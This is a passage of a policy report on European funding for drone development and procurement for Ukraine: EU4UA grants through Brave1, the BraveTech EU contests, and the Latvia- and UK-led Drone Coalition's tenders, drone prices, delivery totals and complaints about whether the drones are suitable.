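In September, however, the defence ministry counted 11 EU-funded grants worth UAH 81 million in total. The average of about UAH 7.4 million is close to the €150,000 maximum, so the ministry was almost certainly counting first-round grants. One of the 12 companies had presumably dropped out or not yet signed its contract.

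The winners had six months, probably until about October, to refine and test their products. The grants could pay for a prototype, trials and intellectual property protection.

At the launch, Fedorov said the €150,000 EU grant was twice Brave1's standard maximum. Brave1 has since raised its own limit to UAH 8 million, slightly more than the EU grant. The EU money is still useful because Ukraine doesn't have to match it.

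The later rounds gave smaller grants for less mature products. Brave1 wants Ukrainian factories to make drone parts that are now imported, and has argued that Ukraine could replace China as Europe's main supplier of them. That is a very distant goal for a programme with under €1.5 million to divide among 31 teams. A €33,000 grant might pay for a first propeller or battery design, but competing with Chinese factories on price takes far more investment.

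AI is not a separate topic in any of the three rounds. Interfax-Ukraine's *Brave1, BRDO launch grant program for high-speed interceptors, radars* (2025) described the first-round interceptors as "autonomous", a word that does not appear in the EU's announcement. The onboard computers in the second round could run guidance software, but the grants are for the hardware.

### BraveTech EU

BraveTech EU is much larger and works as a series of contests. The European Commission and Ukraine announced it in July 2025, with up to €50 million from the EU and a matching €50 million from Ukraine. Martin Jõesaar of the EU Defence Innovation Office in Kyiv said Ukraine would release its half only after evaluating the results of the first events (Smith, 2026, *Europe greenlights defence tech funding in new Brave1 partnership*).

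Companies enter through DefTech Forges, five-day events at which they work on set military problems with help from soldiers and engineers. They need a product at technology readiness level (TRL) 4 or higher. A consortium of Civitta, Starburst Accelerator and Darkstar runs the events for the Commission (European Commission, 2026). The European Defence Agency (EDA), which helps EU members develop military capabilities together, then takes the winners through longer field trials. The agency has €35 million for these trials until the end of 2028.

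The European Defence Agency's *BraveTech EU* describes a cycle of two Forges, each with three winners who receive €120,000 each. All six winners enter a first trial campaign. The best four receive €300,000 each and continue to a second campaign, after which two final winners receive €500,000 each. A company that won at every stage would collect €920,000, and a full cycle would pay out €2.92 million. The organisers hoped to hold Forges every four months for three years. Nine full cycles would distribute about €26 million in prizes, so much of the EU's budget must be for running the events and trials.

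The first two Forges took place in June 2026. Organisers planned to admit about 10 to 15 companies to each. The event in Estonia was for attack drones that can withstand jamming, including autonomous strike drones and software that guides drones in the last stage of flight. The French event was for ground systems such as robots, sensors and automated weapons.

In July the Commission, EDA and Ukraine's defence minister announced the six winners in Kyiv, and the European Defence Agency's *EDA will work with the first group of innovators under BraveTech EU* (2026) lists them:

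- Soraccel, from France, develops systems of several drones that work as a swarm;
- EdgeX Robotics, from Poland, makes a four-wheeled ground robot that can take different equipment;
- Smaesh, from Germany, combines several kinds of radio in one network so that machines and soldiers can stay connected;
- Kova Labs, from Finland, develops fully autonomous systems for use at low altitude;
- Tempterno Defence, from Estonia, has a concept for a rocket launcher against drones and ground targets;
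- Rannon, from Latvia, makes rocket-propelled ammunition with which one drone can shoot at another.

The six winners are all EU companies, so their €720,000 in EU prize money did not support Ukrainian developers, even though Brave1 is a partner in the scheme. Ukraine may still benefit if its forces use the products, and Ukrainian experience helped shape the problems the companies worked on.

The European Defence Agency announced a trial campaign in Portugal, although Nordic Defence Sector's *Six defence startups receive EU funds for tests in Ukraine* reported that the companies would test their products in Ukraine. Portuguese Army experts would help to write the scenarios. One would require several drones to carry out reconnaissance together, and another would test whether a network kept working under deliberate disruption. Such trials can reproduce some of the conditions of the war, but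 they are a weaker test than use against Russian units that are trying to defeat the product. The best four companies were to continue in 2027.

Companies from Ukraine, EU countries and Norway could apply for the second cycle, according to *Ukrainian defense startups can receive 120,000 euros from the EU*. Applications ran from 10 August to 6 September 2026. The topics again included autonomous strike drones and swarms, missile homing systems, and sensors that automatically detect people or vehicles. The organisers scheduled the Forges for 9–13 November in Germany and Romania. The German event, organised by the regional agency Bayern Innovativ, had room for up to 20 companies, according to the agency's *Testing Defense Innovations* (2026). A Ukrainian winner would receive €120,000, the same as any other winner and nearly as much as the largest EU4UA grant, and could receive several times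 more if its product did well in the trials.

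## The Drone Coalition led by Latvia and the United Kingdom

The Drone Coalition is a group of about 20 states that supplies Ukraine with finished drones. It handles far more money than the grant programmes. According to a British minister, it had delivered more than 215,000 drones by about late May 2026. Only a small part of the money seems to go through the coalition's common fund. Each member gives the rest as aid in its own way, and the members don't appear to have published how much of that aid reaches Ukrainian manufacturers.

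### Origin and members

Latvia proposed the coalition, which began on 14 February 2024 at a meeting of the Ukraine Defence Contact Group, the forum of more than 50 states that coordinates military aid. *European coalition to rush first-person-view drones to Ukraine* (Chuter, 2024) reported that the first plan centred on FPV drones, with Latvia and Britain coordinating training, testing and procurement. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Drone Coalition* lists broader aims, including drone manufacturing in the West and a safe Western supply chain for parts, so the donors openly treat the coalition as industrial policy as well as aid.

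By July 2025, 20 states had signed a letter of intent: Latvia, the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Estonia, Lithuania, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Germany, France, Italy, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Czechia, Türkiye, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Finland joined in May 2026. Its contribution came from an existing aid package and required no new funding, according to Euromaidan Press' *Finland already builds drones with a Ukrainian partner* (2026).

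Latvia manages the coalition day to day and provides test ranges, while Britain runs the common fund and the joint tenders. Members don't have to report what they do, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Latvia's path to becoming Europe’s drone powerhouse*.

Brave1 appears to have no formal role in the coalition. The Ukrainian, Latvian and British governments don't mention Brave1 in their descriptions of the coalition, and Ukraine's defence ministry has spoken for Ukraine. A developer from the cluster can bid in a tender like any other company, and a Brave1 grant may have helped it get a product ready.

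### How a Ukrainian request becomes a delivery

Members can supply drones in three ways, which Latvia's then defence minister described in Sprūds (2025), in *Latvia on the path of becoming a drone superpower*:

- A member buys from its own manufacturers. Ukraine gives Latvia a specification, for example, and the ministry approaches Latvian companies, has their drones tested in both countries and orders those that pass.
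- Members pay into the common fund, and Britain buys for all of them through international tenders.
- A member pays Ukrainian manufacturers directly, if it chooses to.

The first joint tender shows that buying through the common fund can take about seven months. Britain and Latvia announced the tender on 3 June 2024, and five weeks later the members signed the memorandum that created the fund. Companies submitted 265 applications. Experts from the member states picked 30 applicants and met them in person to check that they could deliver on time, in quantity and to standard. Fifteen went on to trials in Latvia and five passed, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Latvian-UK led Drone Coalition to deliver 30 000 drones to Ukraine* (2025). On 9 January 2025 the two governments announced contracts with the five for 30,000 FPV drones.

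The tender's two Latvian winners were due to deliver 12,000 of the drones in the first half of 2025. The first 500 left in February, and the last 1,300 were on their way on 22 July, according to UNITED24 Media's *Latvia sends 1300 locally produced drones to Ukraine* (2025). The delay was only about three weeks, but more than 13 months had passed since the tender opened, which is a long time for drones that have to get past Russian jamming. Latvia buys its own FPV drones in stages because the technology changes so quickly, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Additional information about the Drone Coalition*.

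### Pledges and spending by year

The totals for the whole coalition mix several kinds of support, and some are plans:

| Year | Coalition total | Latvia |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | €1.8 billion allocated; later statements say about €2 billion | €20 million |
| 2025 | €2.75 billion planned | About €25 million |
| 2026 | No comparable total apparent | €15 million announced in November 2025, then €50 million in April 2026 |

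The €1.8 billion figure comes from the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Drone coalition for Ukraine has provided drone support* (2024). That total covered drone purchases, investment in Ukrainian factories and payments into the common fund, which then stood at €83 million, less than 5% of the total. An earlier figure of €549 million for pledges in 2024 is hard to trace to an official statement, and none of the later totals accounts for the difference.

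Early in 2025, the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *FPV, bombers, reconnaissance drones, and more* put the support received at over €2 billion, counting both drones and money to buy them. The ministry put the common fund at €176 million, about twice the figure Britain and Latvia were reporting. The ministry's figure may have included pledges that members had not yet paid.

The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Drone Coalition expands and gets stronger* (2025) described the coalition as having allocated €4.5 billion over two years, but this sum combines the 2024 total with a figure that was only planned for 2025. It is unclear whether the members spent all of it.

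In November 2025 Latvia's foreign minister announced €15 million for the Drone Coalition in 2026, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Latvia set to allocate €15m for Drone Capability Coalition in 2026* (2025). By April the defence ministry had €50 million for the year, twice the previous level, and planned to spend it with Latvian manufacturers, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Latvia will host the second international innovation summit Drone Summit 2026* (2026).

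### What a drone costs

The contracts for the first 30,000 drones were worth £45 million, according to the UK government's *30,000 new drones for Ukraine in boost to European security* (2025). That is £1,500 per drone. The Latvian companies' share was €17 million for 12,000 drones, or about €1,417 each.

These two prices look closer than they are because they are in different currencies. Latvia put the total value of the contracts at nearly €54 million, or about €1,800 per drone. The other three companies therefore received roughly €37 million for 18,000 drones. That is an average of about €2,050 per drone, some 45% more than the Latvians received.

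That doesn't prove the Latvian drones were better value. The five companies may have supplied different models, and a drone with a night camera or a longer range costs more. The governments haven't specified whether the price includes batteries, control stations, spare parts, training or warheads. An average price also leaves out the cost of trials and doesn't show how many drones reached a target.

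The average price of the drones Latvia buys for its own aid depends heavily on the mix of types. In 2024 it planned to send 2,500 combat drones of different types for €4 million, or €1,600 each, according to Savage's *Ukraine conflict*. Sprūds put the first year's deliveries at almost 5,000 drones worth nearly €15 million, or about €3,000 each.

### Deliveries and Britain's own aid

Al Carns, then Britain's armed forces minister, gave the highest total for the coalition's deliveries. According to Militarnyi's *Drone Coalition Delivered Over 200,000 UAVs of Various Types to Ukraine* (2026), the coalition had delivered over 215,000 drones: 45,000 FPV drones, more than 150,000 interceptors and 20,000 reconnaissance drones with a range of up to 200 km. He gave the figure after Finland joined in early May 2026 and before he left office on 11 June, most likely at the Riga Drone Summit on 27 May.

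The total is difficult to reconcile with earlier ones. A year before, according to Janes, Sprūds said the coalition had already supplied at least 100,000 drones. Few of those can have been interceptors, because the UK government said in October 2025 that the coalition's interceptors were still in battlefield tests. Yet the 2026 breakdown includes only 65,000 drones of other types. The older figure probably included drones that members had sent on their own, while Carns may have counted mainly joint purchases.

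The number of interceptors also rose quickly. In October 2025 the coalition expected to sign contracts soon for about 35,000, and seven months later Carns said 150,000 had been delivered. Even at the £1,500 price of the first FPV drones, that many interceptors would cost £225 million, three times what the common fund had raised by January 2025. Members may have paid in much more since then, or bought interceptors outside the fund. Carns credited Project Archangel, according to UK Defence Journal's *Carns warns NATO must rewire for drone war at Riga summit* (2026), but the report doesn't cover who paid for the interceptors or which companies built them.

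Britain also sends drones of its own, and Carns counted these separately:

| British aid | Drones | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10,000 | Delivered |
| 2025 | 100,000 | Delivered |
| April 2026 package | At least 120,000 during 2026 | Over 25,000 delivered by 8 September |
| June 2026 package | 150,000 | Pledged |
| November 2026 package | Over 1,000 long-range strike drones | Pledged |

The 2025 figure is plausible. According to Parallel Parliament's *Unmanned Air Systems* (2026), a minister told Parliament that Britain had delivered more than 85,000 drones between April and October 2025, out of 100,000 planned for the financial year. Britain put £600 million into drones for Ukraine that year, an average of £6,000 per planned drone, which is four times the price in the coalition's first contracts.

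Deliveries in 2026 have been slower. By early September, Britain had delivered about 25,000 of the 120,000 drones it had promised, the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said in ForUA's *Велика Британія передала Україні 25 тисяч дронів* (2026). He expected thousands more soon, but Britain would have to deliver nearly 95,000 in under four months to keep its promise.

Britain's June pledge of 150,000 drones is separate from the coalition's 150,000 interceptors. *UK to supply Ukraine with 150,000 drones in $996m aid package* (Singsit, 2026) reports that it was a new British pledge, part of a £752 million aid package. Britain also administers the International Fund for Ukraine, which is separate from the coalition's common fund. The International Fund had raised over £1.3 billion by January 2025 and buys drones among other equipment.

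### Who won the contracts

Ukrainian companies could not compete to supply the first 30,000 drones. The five winners included the two Latvian companies, and neither government named the other three in its announcement. Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands, Latvia and Sweden paid for the drones.

The second tender, in autumn 2024, was for interceptors and FPV drones with more autonomy, and was the first open to Ukrainian companies. They submitted 32% of the interceptor bids, more than any other country, and 26% of the FPV bids, according to Ukrinform's *UAV interceptors*. The Ukrainian defence ministry later said that nearly 20 Ukrainian companies had been "selected". This probably meant that they had reached a further round of assessment, since the coalition planned to buy at most 20 test batches from all countries combined.

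In July 2025, a Latvian company won a contract worth about €24 million for "autonomously guided" drones. The competition drew 163 applicants. Fourteen supplied test batches for trials in Latvia, six went on to trials in Ukraine, and one passed, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Latvian company wins 24 million euro international Drone Coalition procurement* (2025), which does not name the winner.

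By mid-2025, Latvian companies had won about €41 million of business from the common fund, into which Latvia had paid €5 million in 2024. This helps to explain Latvia's enthusiasm for the coalition, but it isn't evidence of favouritism, because the contracts went through competitive trials.

The July contract is also the coalition's clearest purchase of drones that may use AI for guidance. The Ukrainian and Latvian ministries mentioned "autonomous functions" and autonomous guidance but not AI, so the drones could have software that follows a target after the radio link fails, or a simpler system that holds a course. Outside the coalition, Britain has a more explicit AI project with Ukraine. In November 2026, 12 UK-based companies won access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where they can train models on data from battlefield cameras and sensors, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's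 *1000 long range strike drones announced for Ukraine* (2026).

### Complaints about suitability

The July 2025 result drew attention because five of the six finalists had failed. Resilience Media's *Western-built Drones Can’t Deal With Electronic Warfare. One Latvian Drone Manufacturer Could* (2025) cited a source in Ukraine who thought the most likely reason was the last trial, which simulated Russian electronic warfare at the front. The article concluded that most companies outside Ukraine could not keep up with developments at the front.

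Latvia's defence ministry accepted part of the criticism. Its spokeswoman, Guna Gavrilko, agreed that the result could look bad for the other 56 countries in the contact group and said that their companies had to catch up. Britain's defence ministry was satisfied with the outcome but promised to refine the process so that more companies could pass. It added that the trials gave companies their first real chance to show that their drones could fly under jamming.

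Ukrainian companies could enter both of the tenders that might have produced this result. None won, although it isn't known whether any reached the final trials, so the result doesn't show that they would have done better. The trials also worked as intended, because the coalition rejected the weaker drones before buying them in bulk.

Another complaint concerns AtlasPro, a Latvian reconnaissance drone. Ukrainian soldiers said that constant software errors made it unusable and that their drones were in storage, according to UAS Vision's *Ukrainian Troops Halt use of AtlasPro Recon Drones*. The manufacturer, Atlas Aerospace, has said that the drone was tested in combat in Ukraine and resisted jamming. Ukraine received these drones in 2022, two years before the coalition existed, so the case is weak evidence about the coalition's own purchases.

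### Buying at home or paying Ukrainian makers

The donors justify buying from their own companies on economic grounds. Sprūds argued that defence investment returns money to the national economy and that what Latvia learns from supplying Ukraine also strengthens its own army. Britain planned to spend most of its April 2026 package with UK-based companies, including Tekever, Windracers and Malloy Aeronautics, according to the UK government's *UK announces biggest ever drone package for Ukraine to push back Putin* (2026). More than 80% of the money in its £260 million November package is also due to stay in the UK. Domestic jobs probably make such aid easier to defend to voters, and factories outside Ukraine are harder for Russia to attack.

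Yaroslav Filimonov, head of the Ukrainian manufacturer Kvertus, argued at the 2025 Drone Summit that allies should send money and let Ukrainians build the technology. He said no manufacturer outside Ukraine could meet the current standard. The Latvian winner that July was a counterexample, and Filimonov's company stands to gain from such a policy. But he has a good point about speed, since a Ukrainian manufacturer can hear from a unit that a drone has stopped working and change the next batch without waiting for another international tender.

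Denmark has made direct payment for Ukrainian-made weapons a regular form of aid, and other donors have joined the scheme. Under this "Danish model", introduced in 2024, Ukraine's defence ministry proposes weapons from Ukrainian manufacturers, Denmark checks the proposals, and the donor's money pays for the order. Bohdana howitzers were the first purchase. Ukraine gets equipment that its forces have already chosen, and the money supports Ukrainian factories. The donor gives up contracts for its own manufacturers and has to trust Ukrainian procurement.

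That trust carries some risk, because buying drones in Ukraine shortens the distance to the front but evidently doesn't guarantee that they are usable. Serhii Sternenko, a Ukrainian activist who raises money for drones, claimed that more than half of the 2 million FPV drones supplied by the Ukrainian government were unfit for use, according to NV's *Most government-ordered FPV drones are unusable or need overhaul, Sternenko says*. He blamed slow deliveries and the General Staff's control over specifications.

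The coalition's rules allow direct payment to Ukrainian manufacturers, who received some of its reported billions, but the published totals don't show how much. Latvia set aside €10 million in 2025 for joint projects between Latvian and Ukrainian companies. Britain now uses both approaches. According to Maggiani, the 150,000 drones in its June 2026 package are to come from Ukrainian production, financed by a loan backed by Russian assets.
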